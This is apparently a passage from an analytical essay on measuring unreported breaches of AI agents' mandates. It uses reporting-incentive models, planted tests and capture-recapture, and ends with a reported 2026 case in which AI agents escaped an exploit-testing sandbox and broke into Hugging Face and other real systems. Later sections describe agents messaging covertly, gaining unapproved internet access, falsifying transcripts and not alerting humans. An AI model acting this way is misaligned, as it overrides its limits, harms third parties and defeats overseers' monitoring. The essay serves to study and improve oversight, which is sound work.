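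The three had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November the company announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms may not reassure a nervous witness, however. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees one of the assessors, Apollo Research, may speak with. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to an NPR report carried as Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak with more people. Even so, an employee who wanted to tell Apollo about a system's growth would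 have to accept that her employer would hear of the approach first.

California sued OpenAI that week, alleging that it puts growth and fast model development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case may bring out evidence about how the company treated internal warnings.

### Silence without a calculation

Some people stay silent without weighing whether to report, because the growth no longer looks wrong to them. The best-known study of this effect is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. In January 1986, a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed in cold weather, and the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had seen damage to such seals since 1981, although the design allowed for none. They analysed the first case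 and concluded that the remaining safety margin was large enough. Flights continued, and each safe return made further damage look more normal.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed NASA's procedures and recorded their reasoning openly. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. Engineers at the booster manufacturer did object the night before the launch, but their managers overruled them.

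A fleet of AI agents could produce the same effect faster, because it may complete thousands of orders a day without an accident. Suppose retaliation at the retail chain is rare, so a report costs the engineer $25,000, and the value she places on stopping the copies starts at $100,000 and falls by 10% for every month in which nothing goes wrong. After two months that value is $81,000, and a report is worth 0.3 × $81,000 = $24,300 to her. This is less than the report costs her, so by week 9 she no longer wants to report the copies, though she would have in week 1.

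Experience in other industries may help people recognise this drift. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and criticised the company's safety culture. In an essay quoted by thezvi, he writes that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague there who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to draw on such people. NASA had many of them but still came to accept the damaged seals. A newcomer may notice what the experts no longer see, especially if she can compare the fleet with its original limit.

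Doubt also keeps people quiet. If the engineer is only 60% sure that nobody approved the copies, a report is worth 0.6 × $30,000 = $18,000 to her, and she won't risk $25,000 on it. She may also fear embarrassment if she turns out to be wrong. A written mandate would remove most of that doubt.

When responsibility is divided, everyone may be unsure whether anything is wrong. The engineer sees some new logins, the buyer sees orders going to unfamiliar suppliers, and the controller sees a larger server bill. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, and each person may assume that the head of purchasing knows about all of them. This differs from a volunteer's dilemma, in which each witness knows of the breach but hopes that a colleague will report it. Protection from retaliation won't produce a report here, because nobody has connected the signs.

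To find out which problem it has, the chain can ask each of them privately how many copies the fleet may run. Anyone who answers 160 has probably come to accept the growth, and anyone who doesn't know needs to see the mandate. If someone knows the limit is 100, has seen all 160 copies and has said nothing, the reason is more likely to be fear or personal gain.

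## Estimating how much goes undetected

Predicting what one witness will do isn't enough to estimate how many breaches a company is missing, because several people can usually see the same growth and one report is enough to expose it. The extra witnesses help less if they all have the same reason to keep quiet.

### The chance that anyone reports

Let q be the chance that a witness notices a case of growth, and r the reporting rate. Each witness exposes the growth with probability qr and fails to with probability 1 − qr. If n witnesses act independently, they all fail with probability (1 − qr)ⁿ, so

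detection probability = 1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ

Say five people at the retail chain each have a 40% chance of noticing the extra copies. If they report 80% of what they notice, the detection probability is 1 − 0.68⁵ ≈ 85%. If they report only 20%, it is 1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%.

The formula overestimates detection when one bonus covers the whole team. Suppose the bonus stops all five people from reporting at the same time, half the time, perhaps in every quarter when they are close to their target. If they each report 80% of what they notice in the other quarters, the detection probability is 85% in those quarters and 0.5 × 85% ≈ 43% overall. It would be 58% overall if the bonus stopped each person independently half the time, because at least one of them would nearly always be free to report.

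| Witnesses | Detection probability if they act independently | If a shared bonus silences them all half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 16% |
| 5 | 85% | 43% |
| 10 | 98% | 49% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 50% |

The detection probability can't exceed 50%, however many people join the bonus scheme. One more witness outside the scheme, who is just as likely to notice and report, would raise it from 43% to 61%. A shared source of information also limits detection. If all five witnesses count copies on a dashboard that leaves out temporary copies, none of them will notice the temporary ones. The reporting rate may also fall as the team grows, since each witness can wait for another to speak.

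### What an overseer can conclude from silence

Before hearing anything, the controller thinks there is a 20% chance that the fleet has outgrown its mandate. Nobody reports a breach. If d is the detection probability, Bayes' rule gives

chance of growth after silence = 0.2(1 − d) ÷ [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8]

| The five witnesses | Detection probability | Chance of growth after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Report 80% of what they notice | 85% | 3.5% |
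| Do the same, but a shared bonus silences them half the time | 43% | 12.5% |
| Report 20% of what they notice | 34% | 14% |

At a 20% reporting rate, silence should barely reassure her.

The calculation assumes that nobody makes a false report. If there were a 10% chance of one when the fleet was within its limits, the 3.5% would rise only to 3.9%. Reports would be affected more, because they would no longer be conclusive. A report would have a 68% chance of being true if witnesses were honest, and a 46% chance if they reported only 20% of what they noticed.

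A long silence isn't necessarily more convincing than a short one. Suppose half of all bonus schemes silence a team permanently. After years without a report, the controller could be almost sure that a team free to speak had nothing to report, but she wouldn't know whether hers was free to speak. The chance that the system had grown would never fall below 11%.

The fleet keeps growing at 4% a week, reaching 160 copies by week 12 and 256 by week 24. If the witnesses have a fresh chance to notice every four weeks, the chance that nobody has reported by week 12 is 0.3% at the 80% reporting rate and 29% at the 20% rate. At the 20% rate, there is still an 8% chance that nobody has reported by week 24.

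### Statistics and monitors built on past reports

Missing reports also distort any record that depends on reporting. Imagine that breaches at the chain double from 20 to 40 a year, while a new bonus cuts the detection probability from 85% to 34%. Recorded breaches fall from 17 to about 14, so the annual safety report shows an improvement.

Monitoring software trained on staff reports can miss the same kinds of breaches that staff leave unreported. Suppose the chain has had 100 breaches, 50 that slowed the team's work and 50 that sped it up. Staff reported 40 of the breaches that slowed their work and 10 of those that sped it up. An engineer who trains a monitor on these records labels the 50 unreported breaches as normal activity. A monitor that reproduced those labels perfectly would score 100% in the engineer's tests but miss half of the breaches, including 80% of those that sped up the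 work.

Public records of AI incidents have a similar weakness. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes. One research site supplied the largest share of its sources, and companies seldom report the controls that worked, so the counts can't show how common failures are. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' financial filings, adds that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

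METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how misleading a simple count of incidents could be. METR took 24 of its incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The companies in its risk assessment shared only two more, anonymously. Ranking developers by these numbers would mostly penalise Anthropic for publishing more.

Insurers could underprice AI risk if they rely on reported incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a risk index for insuring AI agents, suggests that under-reporting will grow as AI becomes routine and individual incidents attract less coverage. Statisticians can correct part of the undercount. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates how long reports lag behind events, which can be days or months, and adjusts recent counts upwards. It also uses search data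 to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention. But a correction for late reports can't recover incidents that nobody reports.

### Planting harmless breaches

A company can estimate what share of breaches goes unreported by staging some itself, because it then knows the total. The retail chain might start 40 extra copies over several months, each unable to place real orders, and count how many its staff report. If they report 14, the reporting rate is 35%, and the 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) runs from about 22% to 50%. The same rate in 160 tests would narrow the interval to about 28–43%.

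If only one person can see each planted copy, the 35% combines noticing and reporting. Access logs can help separate the two. If 20 of the 40 people opened the page that listed the extra copy, and all 14 reporters were among them, the reporting rate was about 70%, and the main problem is that people aren't looking. When a whole team can see each copy, the result is the team's detection probability, which includes any effect of a shared bonus.

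The planted copies also need to be as profitable as real ones, or the test will only show how often staff report copies they gain nothing by hiding. To measure the effect of the team's bonus, the chain could let a random half of the planted copies count towards it. If staff reported ten of the 20 copies that didn't count and four of the 20 that did, the difference would be 30 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 58 points, so the chain would need more tests to estimate the effect precisely.

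Companies already run tests like this for phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or spread harmful software. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun studied harmless imitation phishing emails that a large company sent to 14,773 employees over 15 months. Frequent computer users reported 22% of the test emails they received, infrequent users reported 10%, and people who used only specialised software reported 8%. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) recorded a reporting rate of 11% at another company, where staff had received almost no training.

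Low rates like these can be enough to expose an email that reaches many people. Lain and colleagues estimated that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between eight and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. An AI system's growth usually has fewer witnesses. If five people each reported at the frequent users' rate, they would have a 71% chance of exposing it. At the specialised users' rate, the chance would be 33%. The employees also gained nothing from the phishing emails, so their rates reflect inattention or the bother of reporting, but not the effect of a bonus.

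Some people report much more often than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 test campaigns among 19,341 university employees, who reported 5.6% of the emails. Employees who had reported one test reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. At those rates, a team of five with one regular reporter would have about a 51% chance of exposing a breach, and a team without one about 19%. A company-wide average can therefore hide teams that report very little.

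### Tests that staff see coming

Airports have used undercover tests for years, and screeners have sometimes failed most of them. US Department of Homeland Security testers posing as passengers got weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to Fortune (2015). Fortune (2017), citing an unnamed source, reported a failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80% in another operation. Screeners have no obvious reason to let a weapon through, so these tests mainly measured whether they noticed it.

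Their managers have a reason to want good results, though. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) describes how staff there defeated the department's tests between August 2003 and May 2004. Control-room staff followed the testers on surveillance cameras and told checkpoint staff what the testers looked like and where they were. The airport's federal security managers denied ordering this, but employees of the private screening contractor provided evidence that one of them had. The practice ended after a control-room employee refused to pass on the descriptions and asked the contractor's management to intervene.

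Tests can lose their value without any such plan. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests by local airport staff with tests by headquarters staff who used the same methods. At passenger checkpoints, the local testers recorded higher detection rates. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said staff often recognised the tests because officials always used the same bag. The detection rates are secret, so the size of the difference isn't public.

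A separate inspection team avoided these problems by waiting until just before a test began to tell the airport's security director. It tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, before word could spread. It also chose airports at random and excluded results from screeners who had already seen the same test item.

The retail chain can adopt most of this. The controller could plant the copies without telling the operations manager, vary their names and sizes, and plant several in different places on the same day. She shouldn't use a real colleague's login, because that would put an innocent person under suspicion.

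### The cost to trust

Planted tests deceive staff, and people who feel tricked may be less willing to report a real problem. Lain and colleagues call for more research into the psychological effects of phishing tests. In their study, employees who were sent to a voluntary training page after failing a test became more likely to fall for later emails. Among those who remembered the page, 43% said it made them feel safe and 40% thought it meant the company was protecting them from bad emails. Staff who know that a company plants breaches might similarly assume that someone else is watching the AI system.

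The company's response seems to affect what employees do next. Lain and colleagues found that employees who received confirmation of a correct report later reported more. In Hydari and colleagues' study, clicking on one test email made an employee 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. Feedback pages that explicitly encouraged reporting could largely remove this effect.

A fair programme would tell staff in advance that there will be tests, but not when. The chain would thank anyone who reported a planted copy, show those who missed it how to report the next one, and publish results only for whole teams. It wouldn't dismiss or fine people for missing a test, since that would give them a reason to warn each other, as the staff in San Francisco did. Whoever receives the reports also needs an answer ready for staff who ask whether something is a test. In the 2023 company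 study, nine employees asked the support team whether the email was genuine, and the team told them about the test and asked them to keep it to themselves.

The company also has to fix the weaknesses its tests reveal. According to GAO, airport inspectors submitted nine weaknesses from their tests to a new process for resolving them, which had formally resolved none by September 2018. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that ignoring the results of a test can be far worse than never running it. Staff at the retail chain who saw their reports of planted copies lead nowhere would have good reason to expect that reports of real copies would lead nowhere too.

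### Checking reports against other records

Planted tests show how staff respond to new breaches, but not how many real ones they have already missed. The company needs a second record of the same events to estimate that number.

US health investigators used this approach in hospitals. They found 299 cases of harm in a sample of 770 patients, then asked the hospitals about 266 of them. The hospitals' own systems had missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). An earlier review, HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that hospitals had recorded only 14% of cases, but it counted only incident reports, while the later review included other monitoring systems.

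More cases went unreported at the next stage. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of the 94 cases hospitals had recorded, rules required them to report 15 to outside authorities, but they had reported five.

Hospital staff weren't necessarily hiding the rest. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, they considered 46% of the missed events known complications or side effects rather than harm, and accepted that they should have recorded 8% of the missed events. Staff may prefer an innocent explanation, but HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* also cites narrow definitions of harm as a cause. A company that finds a similar gap should check whether its staff understand the reporting mandate before suspecting them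 of complicity.

### Estimating what both records missed

The hospital investigators treated their own list as the standard. When neither record is complete, a company can use capture-recapture, which estimates how many cases are missing from both records based on how much they overlap.

Suppose the retail chain's staff report 30 cases of growth in a year. A separate review of the logs finds 40, of which staff had reported 12. Staff therefore reported 30% of the cases in the log review. If they reported the same share of all cases, their 30 reports imply a total of 100:

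estimated total = 30 × 40 ÷ 12 = 100

The two records contain 58 different cases between them (30 + 40 − 12), so both missed about 42 of the estimated 100. With only 12 matches, chance alone could move the estimated total by roughly 35 in either direction.

*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to workplace injuries in 2013. It compared a national register with an insurer's records, treating reports within seven days of each other as the same injury. The two sources contained 82,949 injuries, 31,189 of them in both. The study estimates that both sources missed another 13,522. The simple formula gives about 16,000, which fits the study's percentages better.

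Injuries were more likely to be missing from both sources if the worker's job was insecure or the injury was minor. Both sources missed an estimated 22.6% of injuries among workers with insecure, poorly paid jobs, compared with 15.0% among workers with secure ones. They missed 18% of injuries that needed no hospital or specialist care, compared with 3% of those that put someone in hospital. The figures are consistent with earlier interviews in which workers in insecure jobs said they feared reprisals, though the registers don't record why injuries went unreported.

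The method requires the two sources to be independent, and complicity can easily make them dependent. Suppose the operations manager tells his staff not to report another 60 cases and deletes them from the logs. Neither source contains them, so the calculation still gives 100 when the true total is 160. The Swedish estimates may be too low for a similar reason. Both registers depend on the injured worker to report the injury first, and someone who fears for their job may tell neither the employer nor the insurer.

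The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the log reviewers skip cases that staff have already reported, because the overlap shrinks. If they skipped six of the 12 matching cases, they would find 34 cases with six matches, and the estimate would rise to 170 (30 × 34 ÷ 6).

With only two sources, you can't tell whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three. Combining records that depend on each other also helps. In *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, researchers merged two closely connected official lists of deaths and compared the result with church records.

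For the retail chain, a good third source would be the server company's bills, because the operations team can't edit them. The bills would also help if the AI system itself interfered with the logs. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. A fleet that deleted its own records could hide its growth from the log review and from staff who rely on the same logs, even if all the staff were honest.

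## What OpenAI's staff saw before the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

An investigator who wants to know whether people tolerated a breach depends on what they wrote down at the time. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents is the best-documented case so far, because OpenAI published an account, with dates, of the months before it.

OpenAI reconstructed most of the events in that account afterwards, partly by searching records of millions of past runs, so the date of an event may not be when staff learned of it. For example, the list begins with a file that an AI agent wrote on 20 April, but there is no sign that anyone noticed it then. A fair reading separates what happened from what a person saw, and asks what that person understood, decided and passed on. By that standard, staff had three chances to act before the breach: in late May, on 27 June and around 5 July.

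### The sequence of events

ExploitGym tests whether an AI model can break into software through a known weakness. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that only a few of its staff used. The company switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them.

The AI agents were allowed to fetch software from an internal package store, but not to use the internet or contact each other. They contacted each other by leaving notes in the package store, and they got online through weaknesses in it. The first notes appeared in May, during training runs. Nobody had approved the messaging or the internet access, so both count as growth beyond the agents' mandate.

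| Date (2026) | What was visible | Who saw it | What they decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An AI agent using the message board, and internet access that the rules forbade | An internal team that OpenAI doesn't name | Not recorded | The activity continued, and on 26 June AI agents gained administrator rights over the package store |
| 27 June | An alert about AI agents scanning the research network | On-call staff, who traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | They advised that stopping the run was not required | Heavy use continued until the package store failed late on 4 July |
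| 4–6 July | The outage, then signs of an administrator-level break-in | Incident responders | They took the store offline, revoked logins, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt it | The rebuilt store was running early on 6 July |
| 7 July | A repaired package store | Not recorded | Cyber evaluations resumed | By early on 8 July, AI agents were online again, and they soon started a new message board |
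| 11–13 July | Nothing that anyone at OpenAI connected with Hugging Face | Nobody | No decision | AI agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI staff | They asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected | OpenAI did not yet suspect its own models |
| 19–21 July | A new alert about unusual activity in the package store | Incident responders | They began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours after the alert | OpenAI found the link on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July |

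When the package store stopped working, staff opened a security incident and had a rebuilt version running in about five and a half hours. The runs had continued after the earlier warnings, when AI agents had broken the rules but everything still worked. Similarly, the retail chain's staff reported breaches that slowed their work far more often than breaches that sped it up. But the outage also produced much stronger evidence of a break-in, which could explain the OpenAI staff's different responses even if self-interest played no part.

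The repair closed the weaknesses that responders knew about, but the AI agents found another. It also came too late to undo what the research model had learned. OpenAI trained that model while the message board and the unintended internet access existed, and says training rewarded some of this behaviour. A company that lets an AI system keep unapproved permissions during training may therefore train it to look for them again.

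### Did anyone tolerate the growth?

In late May, the team saw internet access that the rules forbade, so it noticed at least part of the growth. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the team's members tolerated this by keeping it to themselves, or reported it and someone else set the warning aside.

On 27 June, the responders correctly traced the alert to the evaluation and recognised that its AI agents were using the package store to communicate and to reach other machines. They then "advised" that a stop was unnecessary, which suggests that someone else received the advice. If that person had the power to stop the run, then a warning did arrive and people misjudged it.

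According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its significance on 5 and 6 July. Yet on-call staff had identified it more than a week earlier, and the unnamed team had seen it in May. They may have written a note that nobody read, failed to pass the information on at the end of a shift, or chosen not to mention it.

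The AI agents did not report each other either. The outside review *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the July message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*.

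The published record shows that OpenAI missed some signals and discounted others, but it does not establish the motives of the people on call. The outside reviewers can't establish them either, because their work did not cover how OpenAI's staff had handled the earlier warnings.

### Five explanations for the missed warnings

Executives had cited the release schedule when employees warned them about weak monitoring, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations the day after the repair. But a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, so stopping its run would not have directly delayed a launch. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the same evaluations, so a deadline could still have mattered. No public evidence shows that the people on call on 27 June knew of a deadline or stood to lose anything by missing it.

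A company with more records could test this explanation. Suppose the retail chain's staff received 40 similar alerts over two years, 20 in ordinary weeks and 20 in the fortnight before a deadline. They stopped the fleet after eight of the alerts in ordinary weeks and two of those before a deadline. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 55. Chance alone would be unlikely to explain it, but the chain should also check whether the alerts before deadlines were less serious.

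**Unclear ownership** would explain the lost information well. After the attack, OpenAI promised to specify which teams must take part in a response and who may decide to pause an activity or isolate a system. The promise alone is weak evidence, because a company may fix a weakness that did not cause the accident. On 19 July, before any of these changes, responders began stopping the evaluation within hours, so somebody evidently had the authority to stop it once the danger looked serious enough.

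Lost information can lead to a bad decision even if everyone is honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping a run costs $20,000 and an escape costs $500,000. If one alert in 50 signals an escape, continuing has an expected cost of $10,000, so a responder with nothing to gain would let the run continue. If she also knew that AI agents had broken out in May, she might put the chance at one in ten. The expected cost would rise to $50,000, and she would stop the run.

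An AI agent that scans a network during a hacking test may look as if it is just taking the test. OpenAI calls cheating a long-standing problem in training, so staff may have seen the message board as one more example. OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents.

Staff later made a similar misjudgement about a break-in at an Australian government website. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that staff had treated it as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's report *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*.

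But unfamiliarity is also a convenient excuse, and it can't explain everything. By 27 June, responders knew that the AI agents were using one system to reach others, which security staff would recognise as dangerous if a human intruder did it.

Staff may have received too many alerts to review carefully during the evaluation that began on 8 July, which launched tens of thousands of AI agents, but the public record doesn't include the number of alerts. Overload seems unlikely on 27 June, because the responders investigated their alert and diagnosed it correctly.

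A lack of alerts may have been the bigger problem, although on-call staff did receive one two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to warn the researchers running the evaluation. The company estimates that its new monitoring software would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

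There is no public evidence that staff deliberately concealed the activity before the breach by deleting records, relabelling it or telling colleagues to keep quiet. OpenAI told the package store's maker about one weakness on 6 July, a day after finding the break-in, and later published the 27 June decision itself. People trying to hide the whole affair would have had little reason to do either. But the company wrote the account, and outside lawyers worked closely with it on the response, so someone could have left out an awkward message without any outsider noticing.

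The AI agents tried to conceal some of what they did. They researched ways to alter records of their own work because they wrongly believed that the test's scoring software would check how they had found their answers. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors and scoring software ultimately receive. Concealment doesn't explain the 27 June decision, because the responders had already worked out what the agents were doing.

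Unclear ownership and an unfamiliar warning are the explanations that best fit the record, and both could easily have contributed. Deadline pressure is also possible. An excess of alerts doesn't explain the decision on 27 June well, and the record doesn't support concealment by the people on call. The company's internal records could change this ranking. An organisation investigating its own case should look for the following evidence.

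| Explanation | What the internal records should contain if it is right |
|---|---|
| Deadline pressure | Messages about the schedule, and fewer stops as a release approaches |
| Unclear ownership | Notes that nobody picked up, and different answers about who could stop the run |
| Unfamiliar warning | A written, honest reason for continuing, often filed under the wrong category |
| Too many alerts | A backlog, unopened alerts and very quick decisions |
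| Concealment | Deleted or altered records, misleading labels, or instructions to stay quiet |

### "Could have", "should have" and "ignored or missed"

In its August report, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, paraphrases this as "should have". The change matters to anyone looking for an admission of fault, because "should have" means that staff failed to do something they ought to have done. OpenAI's report uses only "could have" about these signals, which means that an earlier response was possible.

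OpenAI has been more direct about its failure to tell people promptly. *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report by Antena 3 based on Guardian Australia's coverage, recounts that Jason Kwon told the Australian hearing on 6 October that OpenAI should have informed the affected parties much earlier. His apology concerned disclosure after the discovery, so it isn't an admission about the staff on call in June.

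The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, uses a third wording, alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its AI agents had escaped. Staff could have tolerated the growth only if they noticed a sign and ignored it, but the state can argue that OpenAI's oversight was inadequate in either case.

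The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If a written policy required staff to stop the run on 27 June, their decision would look much more like toleration. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had been open about the problem and would continue to work with the state.

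According to OpenAI, an internal alert on 19 July started its investigation, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day, after finding stolen logins. Hugging Face then supplied information that helped confirm the link. The complaint simplifies this by describing OpenAI as claiming that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it.

The US Congress has added less information. In September, Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour, and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). As of early December, he does not appear to have published any findings.

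### What outsiders found later

OpenAI's August report did not cover everything its AI agents had done. Outsiders then found other activity, and their discoveries help show how much the company knew before anyone asked.

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that AI agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts. From 13 May, the agents used the accounts to send oddly formatted files to the site's servers. Other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in but found no sign of an actual breach. OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent used a stolen login on 13 May to search for a file, but the probing seemed to go further. Pusateri told Reuters that OpenAI had privately notified Hugging Face about the newly found activity.

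Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching this behaviour in May could have prevented the July attack. That is plausible, because OpenAI could have removed the message board before the research model learned to use it. But when OpenAI closed some routes on 5 and 6 July, the AI agents found another within two days, so an earlier response would have needed to change or stop the training.

A second case involved activity on RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised its AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity. If they are right, the employees had failed to notice it, which suggests that OpenAI's first search of its own records was incomplete.

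The German website is more troubling. In May, a group of AI agents began using the comments on the site, a disused wiki, as another message board. NPR reported in September that the researchers who investigated it wrote that OpenAI appeared to know of this activity and never disclosed it. OpenAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment. The researchers were judging from outside what the company knew. Even if they are right, not disclosing the activity is weaker evidence of concealment than deleting a record or misleading someone who asked would be.

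On 19 June, an AI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This was eight days before OpenAI's on-call staff decided not to stop ExploitGym. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. On 10 September, it emailed a government address meant for security tips from the public.

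OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and at least another 29 to report it. It said its review found no evidence that the AI agent had accessed patients' records. On 1 September, before OpenAI reported the break-in, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. Antena 3 reports that they did not discuss the break-in, though it is unclear whether Altman knew about it.

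Australia caused some of the later delay. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after the email was sent. The warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, so the delay could happen without anyone hiding anything.

### How long the companies took to disclose

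In cases like these, the time between an event and its discovery depends mainly on monitoring, while the time between discovery and disclosure depends more on people's willingness to speak. A company may take two months to find a breach because its software is poor, but if it waits a month after finding one to tell the victim, it has chosen to wait and should explain why.

| Company and incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told the victim or the public |
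|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI: earlier probing of Hugging Face | From 13 May | Partly by August; the rest apparently after an outsider found it | Partly in August; Hugging Face later learned of the rest |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | Unclear | After outsiders found it, according to Reuters' sources | After outsiders found it |
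| OpenAI: German wiki | From May | Unclear; researchers think it knew before they published | Not disclosed before researchers published |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July |
| Meta: real-world systems | Unclear | Unclear | By 26 August |
| Google | No comparable public case identified | Not applicable | Not applicable |

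OpenAI told Hugging Face about its involvement on the day it found the link, but took about a month to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, possibly because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and silence would have done little to protect OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack was also far more serious, and investigators reviewing billions of runs may have had many smaller cases waiting. Two incidents are too few to tell these explanations apart.

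OpenAI gave notice sooner once it was under scrutiny. Jason Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI had notified the government of New South Wales, Australia, of another break-in within 48 hours, according to TVN24. He said new real-time monitoring had made this possible. OpenAI had also changed its policy to notify affected parties before it fully understood what had happened.

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. The models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. If staff found the breaches only after OpenAI's announcement, they disclosed them within nine days but had missed the earliest for about three months. If they found them sooner, they took longer to disclose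 them. Dave Orr, who is responsible for safeguards at Anthropic, told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of records after the Hugging Face attack and found nothing like the Australian break-ins.

Even less is public about Meta's breach. Axios reported on 26 August that both Meta and Anthropic had acknowledged, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Without the dates of Meta's breach and its discovery, neither delay can be calculated. Axios mentions no such admission by Google. Google may have had no breach, not found one or not disclosed one, so its blank row in the table is not evidence of better control.

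OpenAI may also have undisclosed incidents. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report citing NBC News, says the company had made only 27 of these cases public. If both figures are right and use the same definition, the public knew of about a third at most. Readers can't use these figures to rank OpenAI against companies that searched fewer runs.

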